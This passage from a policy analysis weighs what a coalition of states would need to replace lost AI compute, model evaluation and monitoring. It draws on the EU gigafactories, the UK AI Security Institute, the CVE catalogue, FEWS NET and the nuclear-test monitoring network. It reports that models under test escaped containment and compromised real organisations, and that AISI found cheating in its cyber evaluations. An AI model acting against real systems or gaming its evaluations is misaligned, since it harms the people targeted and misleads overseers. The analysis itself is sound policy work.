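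JUPITER could cover a shortfall of 15,000 accelerators, but only if its current users gave up more than 60% of its 24,000 GPUs. It couldn't cover 30,000 even if they gave up all of them. EuroHPC also has a network of 19 "AI Factories", centres that give companies and researchers access to AI computing. *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* (Diário de Notícias, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that some were working and others were still under construction. A planner should count only the working centres, and only the computing time their users could spare.

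The gigafactories are much further off. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes a call for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. EU grants for the first phase add up to €1 billion. This is probably the money that *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes as committed, since the rest depends on a second phase, national budgets and investors.

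The minimum size is also smaller than the 100,000 chips per site in the original plan. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that medium sites must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory and later triple that number. Large sites must eventually have at least four times as many as that AI Factory. If the benchmark is JUPITER, the minimums are 72,000 processors at each medium site and 96,000 at each large one, or 576,000 across all seven. At Bernstein's price, those processors would cost about $106 billion, roughly three times the planned investment. The sites will therefore need cheaper processors or more money, or fewer sites will be built.

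The Commission announced its AI gigafactories plan in February 2025 and at one point expected to choose the sites by the end of that year. It did not open the call until 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the deadline was postponed to 3 December for the larger sites and to 4 February 2027 for the others. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for the larger sites has since moved again, to 30 December.

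Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts. She hoped projects could start within a year. If the first contract came in November 2027, the site could open as late as May 2029, 51 months after the announcement. About 33 of those months would have been spent finding partners and money before construction began. A coalition may take longer to reach agreement among its members than to get a grid connection. It could shorten the wait by deciding in advance who would pay, where the machines would go and who could use them first.

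### Pooled development of advanced models

Two proposals go much further than replacing lost machines and would have mid-sized countries develop their own frontier models. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion. These figures cover one cluster and one run, but a developer would need several runs and many experiments. The paper warns that its projections may be unreliable. It estimated $1.1 billion for a leading run in 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

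Leicht prices a whole organisation and arrives at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class accelerators in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public and political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
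| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

According to the blueprint, countries will get by with less compute by making good research choices, as the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done. Leicht thinks the published training costs of Chinese models are misleading because they leave out experiments, later rounds of training and the AI agents that help with the research. If he is right, a coalition that budgeted for one 2028 cluster could pay for only a small part of the work. He admits that his own figures could be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

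The proposals also disagree about renting compute. Abecassis and colleagues accept it as a start but warn that it creates vulnerabilities over time, since a foreign provider could cut off access or interfere with the models. Leicht would rent whatever was available so that researchers could start on the first day, and would take government supercomputers from their current users. He reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster. At that rate, his rental budget would last 20 months.

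Both plans assume that the United States will keep selling chips, which Leicht treats as the hardest part. He proposes that members threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington stops the sales, and he hopes Nvidia would lobby on their behalf. He admits the threat would be very risky and doubts governments will ever attempt the project.

The invented coalition doesn't need anything on this scale. Leicht's 3 million accelerators are 30 times the coalition's entire pool. Either plan would make sense only if members decided they had to be able to develop frontier models, which would change their essential need as well as their provider.

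### DeepL and dependence on American suppliers

A coalition that builds a new data centre may still depend on the same country. Before opening its gigafactory call, the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, to secure the hardware. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that the dependence extends beyond chips to the software and customers that a data centre needs, and that public investment could make it worse.

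Kaltheuner and Saari's main example is DeepL, a German translation company that trains its own models in Sweden. It used to process customers' data only on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, and advertised this to people worried about privacy. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use AWS. Kaltheuner and Saari think DeepL had little choice. Multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, especially for live voice translation, and a data centre in southern Sweden is too far from many of them. Building its own sites around the world would have meant heavy borrowing shortly before a planned stock-market listing. AWS also runs a marketplace where large companies already buy software. Kaltheuner and Saari are inferring DeepL's motives, but their inferences fit the company's situation.

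The same could happen to models trained in a gigafactory. A developer might train a European model on a public computer, then run it on an American cloud to reach customers. Kaltheuner and Saari also describe why European cloud companies struggle to offer an alternative. The most advanced closed models run mainly on the large American clouds, so European companies have to offer open-weight models. The largest of these need many expensive GPUs, which would sit idle until enough customers came. AWS, Google and Microsoft can use spare GPUs for their own services, but a European company can't and may have to rent its new data centre to an American AI firm to fill it.

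Leicht's related criticism in *Datacenter Delusions* is that many countries buying compute have no realistic plan for using it. An idle data centre would give them little protection.

The objection is convincing for a government that wants to create a competitive cloud industry, but weaker for a coalition that wants to keep an essential service running. DeepL needed customers worldwide, while the hypothetical coalition's users are its own members, who can agree to use its machines even if AWS is faster. DeepL also chose to move. Because it owned its servers, it could have stayed independent for as long as it was willing to accept slower growth.

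Owning compute also slows the effect of a withdrawal, because installed machines keep running after a ban on chip sales. For models, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, instead of relying on continued access to a distributor. A coalition that does this and owns its accelerators could keep working during a dispute like the one over Fable 5, although its models would gradually fall behind.

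The machines would still wear out, and without spare parts the coalition would slowly drop below its essential need. Suppose that 5% of the accelerators fail each year and nobody can replace them. Of 15,000 new ones, about 12,900 would still work after three years. To have 15,000 left then, the coalition would have to buy about 17,500 at the start, which would add $460 million to the $2.8 billion. The extra accelerators would give members three years to find another supplier or settle the dispute, though the coalition would still depend on American chips.

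## What it would take to replace shared evaluation

Evaluation costs far less than compute but may be harder for a coalition to replace. *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report from reporter.gr, puts the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at about £66 million, roughly 3% of the price of 15,000 new accelerators. Even with that budget, the institute could not test one of the most capable new models in September 2026 because the developer had not given it access.

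### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model, test tasks, isolated computers, data on how people perform at the same tasks, staff, and a record of past results. A coalition with enough money can rebuild most of these, but access to the model depends on permission.

How much permission an evaluator needs depends on the model and the type of access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and customers can usually pay to use a closed one after its release. Only the developer can provide a closed model before release or with its safeguards turned off. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers' goodwill. Parliament could give it that power, but a British law would not override a US government order. American testers also started with voluntary access.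 *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the 2024 agreements giving the US government access to the two companies' models were not legally binding.

An evaluator has to keep paying for new test tasks, because they take time to build and go out of date. AISI worked with the American security firm SpecterOps on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. Designing, building and securing it took five months, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The test therefore distinguishes those two generations but can't be used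 to rank stronger models.

Running a test costs much less than building one. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. If six people had spent five months building Zero Energy, at a hypothetical £10,000 each per month, their work would have cost £300,000, as much as about 900 runs at $429 each.

A model that is practising attacks has to run on computers isolated from real systems. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of the work. The changes took two months at most, but several teams worked on them with help from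 the National Cyber Security Centre, and a new evaluator would first have to hire staff with similar skills.

Evaluators use human comparison data to interpret scores. Paying ten experts to spend about 20 hours each on AISI's 32-step simulated attack would cost about £20,000 at an illustrative rate of £100 an hour. That is a small sum, but the experts must have the right skills and must not have seen the task before.

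In June 2023 the British government's technology department had one AI researcher, and 11 months later AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI attracted them despite paying less than private companies, so a coalition that offered the same salaries without the same access to new models might not recruit as well.

The record of past results is easy to overlook. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, which let it show how fast AI abilities were growing. A successor could run new tasks on models that are still available, but would need developers' help to test any they had retired. The cheapest protection is to give every member a copy of the results, including the settings of each test.

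| Part | Evidence from AISI | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, with no price | Consent of the developer, and possibly its government |
| Test tasks | Five months for one network | Money and experts, repeatedly |
| Isolated computers | Up to two months to rebuild controls | Money and engineers |
| Human comparison data | About 20 expert hours per attempt | Money and suitable experts |
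| Staff | From one to over 30 researchers in 11 months | Money and interesting work |
| Past results | More than 30 systems in two years | Copies made in advance |

AISI's budget is a poor guide to what a small coalition would have to spend, because the institute also does research and gives grants. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each employee costs £150,000 a year, a team of 30 would cost £4.5 million a year, about 7% of AISI's budget. A team of that size might be enough for a functional replacement that tested only the abilities the coalition worried about most.

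### Irregular and its customers

Developers also buy evaluation from outside firms, and several can end up using the same one. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023, hosts tests of how well new models can carry out cyber attacks. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. It has about 35 employees according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report that draws on CNBC, or about 45 according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*.

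In the summer of 2026 these developers disclosed that models had compromised real organisations during tests. Irregular's set-up had left the models with internet access that they shouldn't have had. The companies' own statements, mostly as news outlets relay them, connect the following incidents to that error:

| Developer | Incidents linked to Irregular's set-up | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|
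| Anthropic | Three, in six test runs | Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI | One that OpenAI described on 4 August | OpenAI and Irregular |
| Meta | One | Irregular, which informed Meta |
| Google | Part of the same problem | Irregular |

The Anthropic count comes from the company's review of 141,006 runs, which The Blaze summarises in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Google disclosed last, in September, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

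Press accounts disagree about OpenAI because its models were involved in more than one breach that summer. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) attributes that breach to Irregular's error as well, but this is most likely wrong. OpenAI's statement of 4 August, as Antena 3 relays it, concerned a fault in Irregular's test platform. The target in that test was a different site, which The Indian Express describes as sharing its name with a fictional company. Irregular also insists that its error did not involve a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), whereas The Next Web says the models broke out of a sandbox before they reached Hugging Face.

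The incidents interrupted testing. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. Semafor reports that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests until it had a better way of containing them. Until then, even customers whose models had caused no trouble could not get tests with internet access from Irregular.

OpenAI and Anthropic still said they would keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. They may have had few alternatives. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads AI work at the startup Von, told CNBC that only a handful of organisations, including Apollo Research and the non-profit METR, can do such tests at the highest level. Or the developers may simply have thought Irregular could correct a configuration error. A developer that changed testers would need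 new tasks and could not directly compare the new results with its old ones.

Anthropic noticed the problem first and alerted Irregular, which told the other developers in late July. One customer's review helped them all, which is an advantage of sharing a supplier. The public learned much more slowly, because the developers' disclosures came out over seven weeks. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that in early August the firm declined to say whether other clients were affected. A coalition could avoid such a delay by requiring its evaluator to report any serious fault to all members at once.

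### Britain's access to American models

Irregular's customers had to interrupt tests because something had gone wrong. AISI lost access to models because someone decided to withhold them.

In June 2026, days after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing, although similar American bodies had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had the model. He added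 that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless American testers had gone first each time.

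The request only concerned who would test first, but testing second could mean testing after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models two days before Politico's report. If a model comes out before the American review finishes, AISI can't warn the developer about a danger before the public gets the model, which is a large part of its job. It could still test the public version as a customer, but with the safeguards on.

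AISI kept its budget, researchers, computers and test tasks throughout, so an inventory of its assets would have shown no loss. Yet it could not do some of its most important work. Its time to survive was zero for each model it didn't receive, since nobody can stockpile access to a model that doesn't exist yet. On 24 October the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money can pay for better tests and safer computers, but it doesn't give AISI a right to access any model.

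By then the White House had restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which matches the time since Politico's report. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

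Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example doesn't show that AISI had regained access to their models. There is better evidence for OpenAI, because on 1 December AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards disabled. Neither announcement shows whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. The government avoids giving a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so outsiders may not learn of the next interruption until a journalist reports it.

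The arrangement is still voluntary. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Pre-release access may also come late. AISI warned in a letter to the prime minister, reported by Inc. Russia, that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and might never release some of them.

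Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access directly with one another, according to the University of Surrey. Britain and the United States tried something similar in April 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, but this didn't prevent the White House's request in 2026. A more useful guarantee would set a deadline, for example by giving American testers two weeks with a new model before British testers receive it automatically. Even then, Washington could break the agreement if it thought the danger serious enough.

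### When a second evaluator adds independence

A coalition could pay for a second evaluator as a backup. Whether this helps depends on what the two evaluators have in common, and on whether the coalition fears losing an input or getting a wrong result.

| What both evaluators use | If the supplier withdraws it | If it contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| Open test software | Both keep the copies they have | Both may report the same wrong score |
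| Tasks from one firm | Both keep old tasks but get no new ones | Both may misjudge the same ability |
| One developer's permission to test its model | Both stop | Both may see the same incomplete version |

Shared software is the smallest problem. AISI released its test framework, Inspect, as open source in 2024, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. If AISI stopped supporting Inspect, they could keep using it and share the cost of maintenance. An error in how Inspect records results could still affect all of them, so they should occasionally repeat a few important tests with different software.

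Shared tasks reduce independence more. Zero Energy contained a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A second institute using an exact copy of the network would have repeated the error, and its matching result would have seemed to confirm the first.

Suppose a flaw in the tasks makes an evaluator miss a dangerous ability 5% of the time, and its own mistakes make it miss another 5%. One evaluator then misses the ability about 10% of the time. If a second evaluator uses different tasks and errs independently, both miss it only about 1% of the time. If the two share tasks, both miss it about 5% of the time, because the second can't correct the flaw they have in common. These percentages are invented, but however many evaluators the coalition adds, the chance that all of them miss the ability can't fall below the chance of a miss caused by the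 tasks they share.

Evaluators that use different tasks may not be independent either. AISI and Irregular ran separate tests, but in both cases models acted against real organisations, because neither evaluator's precautions had kept up with models' growing ability to act on their own. Both evaluators restricted their work in August 2026. A coalition that relied on one as a backup for the other would have found both short of capacity for some of the riskiest cyber tests.

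Model access is the hardest component to back up. Losing the developer's permission is enough to stop an evaluation, so more evaluators in Britain would not have helped with Mythos 5.1. An evaluator in the United States might have had access, but American restrictions or the developer's terms could stop it from sharing the results with foreign members. The coalition would need to settle in writing whether results could be shared before it treated the American evaluator as a substitute.

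Members of the invented coalition should therefore check whether developers have given A's and B's platforms separate permissions. If A has a contract for pre-release access and B tests models only after release, B can keep evaluation running but can't give members the early warning they got from A.

### Open software and open-weight models

A new evaluator can build on what AISI has already published. Besides Inspect, this includes dozens of ready-made tests, tools for running agents in isolation, software for checking what an agent did, and parts of the engineering behind AISI's own evaluations. A coalition could download all of this and practise using it before its provider withdrew.

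Developers may train models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, so a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers. The software also needs people who can interpret what it records. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a tester who looks only at the final score can be misled. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing can change a model's measured ability. A successor that used the same tasks with a smaller limit might therefore conclude that a new model was safer than it was.

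Open-weight models can partly replace access to closed ones. A developer can't easily take back weights that members have downloaded, and testers can examine a model for as long as they like. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

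The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that the close results came from 70 separate tasks, and that the gap between open and closed models was wider in simulated networks, where a model has to plan a long attack. AISI also cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match closed models' more recent jumps in ability. A coalition that tested only open-weight models would probably see a dangerous ability months after a closed model had it, and might not see it at all.

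Open-weight models are more useful for keeping an evaluation service ready. Suppose the invented coalition still wants to warn members within two weeks of getting access to a new model. If a developer refuses access for three months, the staff can use open models to check that the computers are isolated, find mistakes in new tasks and compare their test scores for those models with other institutes' scores. When access returns, they can spend the two weeks testing the new model instead of repairing their equipment.

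## What it would take to replace shared monitoring

An institute that loses access to a model for three months can still test it when access returns, but a three-month gap in monitoring may never be filled, because companies may have deleted their logs by then and perhaps no satellite photographed the sites. Rebuilding the monitoring service costs little compared with buying accelerators, but much of the work has to happen before the provider leaves.

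### Incidents, data centres and usage logs

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors AI incidents through a public record, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The record draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have caused it. A third OpenAI model writes the summaries and helps to merge duplicates. About 1,000 events go in each day, and the OECD gives two different figures for how many come out, around 10 and around 30.

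The OECD's record therefore depends on one news service and one AI developer, whose models appear in it. Its entry on the faulty tests at Irregular, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google, which disclosed its part weeks later. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later articles may become separate events.

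If OpenAI withdrew, the OECD could use another company's model or an open-weight one. But a different model might distinguish incidents from hazards differently, so the change of model could itself cause a jump in the numbers. The OECD had this problem when it changed its method in November 2024. It has been reclassifying older events ever since, which it can do because the old news articles still exist.

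News coverage misses some incidents, though. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents, and a near miss inside a company may never reach the press, so someone in the company has to report it. The OECD is developing a process for open submissions, and its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) offers 29 criteria that different countries can use to describe incidents in the same way.

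Another kind of monitoring tracks data centres and chips. Epoch AI does this from outside, using satellite images, chip sales and customs records. A government or institute that can get images and hire analysts could do similar work. Outsiders can see buildings much better than they can count chips. Epoch's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China, for example, has a very wide range. Power meters or an inventory inside the building would give better numbers, but the owner would have to allow them.

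Developers also keep logs of how people use their models, as Anthropic does under its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5. A coalition member can log its own requests, but it can't learn from them how other people misuse the same model. Open-weight models may have no central log, since anyone can run a private copy.

| What is monitored | Who does it now | Who else could | What a withdrawal would remove |
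|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The OECD, from news reports | An institute with a news feed and a way to sort it | New entries, though staff could add many public incidents later |
| Data centres and chips | Epoch AI, from images and trade data | Governments and institutes that can get the same data | New observations, unless someone else made them at the time |
| Use of models | Developers, from their own logs | Nobody in full, although users can log their own requests | The developer's whole record, for good once it deletes the logs |

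The existing monitoring services use public evidence or what companies choose to share. No international body operates a system for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI. Inspectors with a right to enter data centres, chips that report their location to a treaty body, and tamper-proof records of training runs are only proposals.

Other fields have run shared monitoring for decades, and in two of them the United States recently stopped paying or nearly did.

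### The CVE catalogue and its 2025 funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme numbers publicly known software flaws so that vendors' patches, scanning tools and government warnings can all use the same number for the same flaw. MITRE runs it under contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, the US government has always been the programme's only funder.

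On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned in a letter that funding for the CVE programme was about to run out. The $57.8 million contract was due to expire the next day, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*, but on the evening of the 15th CISA used an option to extend it until March 2026. If the contract had lapsed, the old records would have stayed available on GitHub, but MITRE would have added no new ones and the programme's website would eventually have closed.

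A copy of the old records would have helped with only part of the work. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) counts more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by 18 September, or about 1,800 a week. At that rate, a four-week stop would leave about 7,000 flaws without a shared number. Someone could number them afterwards from vendors' notices, but defenders need the numbers while deciding what to repair.

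CISA later said there had been no funding issue, according to a sceptical Energy Central blog post, *No funding issue and other fairy stories*. Even if that is right, users could not have known this on 15 April and had to prepare for a withdrawal at one day's notice.

Several organisations then built or expanded alternatives. After a year of planning, a group of CVE board members announced a non-profit foundation to take over the programme. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them. On 16 April, a group connected with Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, announced a decentralised system called GCVE.

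GCVE gives each participating organisation its own number, which becomes part of every identifier it issues. Organisations can therefore assign identifiers to flaws without consulting each other or creating duplicates. A signed directory lists where each organisation publishes, and users collect records from those they trust. The record format derives from CVE's, and GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE entries, so users can keep using the old catalogue (Dulaunoy, 2026, *GCVE*). A small organisation can take part by publishing a plain file.

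In January 2026, GCVE (2026) opened a public database that combines more than 25 sources. GCVE reports that seven more organisations joined as numbering authorities in the eleven weeks to 13 August. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a separate vulnerability database. But CyberScoop reports that ENISA's database uses CIRCL's software, so a serious fault in that software could affect both European alternatives.

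ENISA has taken a larger role within CVE. In November 2025 it became one of the programme's "roots", which oversee other numbering organisations. In December 2026 it joined CISA and MITRE at the top level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. Europeans can now recruit and supervise their own numbering organisations, but still under the programme's common rules. ENISA's new role therefore creates a second centre of expertise more than a separate catalogue.

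The original programme's funding also became more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, from people familiar with the programme, that CISA had moved it from leftover money to a protected line in its budget, though the amount is secret. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 21 January record that there would be no funding cliff in March. They also record that a member asked to see the contract and could not, so the board can't tell users when funding will next be at risk.

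CISA has argued that fragmenting the catalogue would erode trust in it. This concern has some merit because two lists with different names for the same flaw can lead a defender to repair it twice or overlook it. GCVE reduces the problem by keeping the old numbers and linking related records. It is more important for a coalition to agree on the format than on a single host.

### FEWS NET's five months offline

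Users of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) lost their service, which CVE's users had only feared. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had funded the network for four decades. The network's analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger six to nine months ahead, which gives aid groups time to ship food. In 2024 its reports helped USAID choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

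The network went offline on 30 January 2025, after the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered work to stop (Chase-Lubitz, 2025, *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*). Its forecasts and past data disappeared from the website, so users kept only what they had saved. The network covered nearly 30 countries, including Kenya, whose drought agency had worked with it to produce regular national and county outlooks (Njeru, *Kenya relies on USAid famine warning system*).

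FEWS NET relaunched its website in late June, almost five months after going offline, though NPR reports that the suspension lasted six months. The network normally published dozens of reports a year but published only one while it was offline (Mersie, 2025, *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*). Restarting it was much easier than building a new network because the contractors who did the work still existed and could resume it. Even so, FEWS NET expected to need further months to restore full coverage.

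Analysts can rebuild some of the missing record, for example by looking at satellite images of fields from March 2025. But they can't go back and ask families what they were eating that month, and a forecast that arrives after the harvest has failed is too late for moving food. An aid expert quoted by Michigan Public (2025) said the shutdown had left a gap in the information decision-makers use to plan.

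According to Devex's *After decades of progress, USAID cuts could blind the world to famine*, USAID's closure also crippled the apparent substitute for FEWS NET, the UN-coordinated Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). In Ethiopia, the IPC could not have replaced FEWS NET anyway, because the government had expelled it in 2021. An analyst who had counted the two as independent sources would have missed their shared dependence on USAID money and the IPC's lack of access in Ethiopia.

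The network's return was also incomplete. NPR found that the network's outlook of 14 August 2026 left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, and that the network had published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn. About 6.5 million people in Somalia faced acute hunger. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, thought the administration didn't want its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. On 31 August it promised that reporting on the three countries would resume in September.

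Konyndyk's explanation is an allegation, but the conflict of interest exists whatever the motive. A funder who can remove one country from a report can hide a problem without closing the service. A coalition should therefore check whether entries about particular companies or countries have stopped, as well as whether its registry is online.

### Nuclear test monitoring without American stations

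Many governments jointly pay for the network that monitors the treaty banning nuclear tests. When complete, it will have 337 facilities, including stations that detect shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs the network even though the treaty isn't in force. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

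Nobody can repeat the measurements of a nuclear explosion later, because a seismic wave passes a station once and the radioactive xenon decays within weeks. After North Korea's test in October 2006, data from the monitoring network's gas detectors were crucial, according to CTBTO (2008). If those detectors had been off, a bigger budget in 2007 couldn't have recovered the evidence.

The CTBTO's 2008 budget was $56.58 million plus €43.57 million, or roughly $120 million at that year's exchange rates. It was meant to pay for maintaining the 250 stations already built and helping to add another 35. The United States owed 22.3% of it, and its share was still 22% in 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If the United States had stopped paying then, the other members would have had to raise their contributions by 28% to keep the budget the same, which is a large increase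 but far easier than finding a new funder for the whole system.

American support has been uncertain before. The Arms Control Association says the United States could have lost its vote in 2008 or 2009 because of unpaid dues. Later, the House of Representatives voted to stop all American funding except the money for the monitoring stations. That exception would not have covered the Vienna centre, which turns the stations' raw measurements into findings.

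Losing the US stations would be a different problem. The United States hosts 39 of the 337 facilities, more than any other country, and pays to run them, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contribution by the United States*. Without them, at most 298 (88%) would remain. How well those could detect a test would depend on their locations, not just their number. Losing one station among many neighbours might change little, while losing one on a remote island could leave a large stretch of ocean poorly covered. Another government could pay for a new instrument, but it would need permission to put one on American soil.

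The CTBTO could partly compensate for losing the US stations by using evidence from thousands of civilian seismic stations and several governments' intelligence services. Having several funders also makes smaller repairs possible. In 2025, contributions from Italy and the European Union helped restore data from two stations in Indonesia, according to CTBTO (2025). However, the United States has never removed its stations, so it is unproven whether the network could function without them.

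### Where AI is harder to monitor

A coalition can learn from the three cases. CVE's common format let newcomers build on its records instead of starting again. Copies on GitHub would have preserved its past records, whereas FEWS NET's users lost access to old data as well as new reports. The CTBTO could lose its largest contributor and still have most of its budget. A second service protected users less when the same agency paid for both.

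Information that a provider withholds will be harder to replace for an AI record than for records of software flaws, hunger or nuclear tests, because the provider often owns the system being observed. Outside researchers can buy a software product and examine it for flaws. Doctors and traders who have nothing to do with FEWS NET can see hunger. Other countries can detect the tremors from an underground nuclear explosion, whether or not the government responsible wants them to know. But the clearest evidence of what happens inside a closed AI model is in logs on machines that belong to the developer or its cloud company.

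The difference is smallest for incidents that hurt people or break into other organisations, since victims can report them. It is greatest for near misses and for models that a developer uses only internally. Data centres fall in between, because satellite images can reveal a new building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the machines inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

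A developer may also cut off a coalition's access to a model and stop sharing data on its misuse at the same time. Someone could still use the model to attack the coalition's members, so their need for that data could rise just as they lose it. A copy of old logs would show past methods of attack but not new ones.

A legal duty to report serious incidents would help more than a second database, because it wouldn't depend on a commercial relationship. It would work best if imposed by the developer's home country. A coalition of other states could require reports as a condition of selling in their markets, but this would give them little power over a company that has already left those markets.

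### The registry that C runs on A's machines

In the invented coalition, provider C runs the monitoring registry on machines rented from A, and members sign in through A. If A withdraws, members are locked out and C loses the database, so C has to rebuild the registry from members' weekly copies. If C owned the machines, members would only be locked out, and C could give them new passwords.

Suppose the registry adds 10 incidents a day, six from the news and four from confidential reports by developers. C needs eight weeks to restore the service elsewhere, and the members' last copy stays useful for two weeks, so they go six weeks without an adequate registry. Meanwhile, members could search old newspapers for the public incidents, but developers would have nowhere to send their confidential reports.

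The coalition could instead copy the registry every day and let every member accept reports on the same form. Following GCVE's example, each member would have its own prefix for numbering incidents, so that C could merge the lists later without duplicates. If A withdraws just before the next copy is due, the results are:

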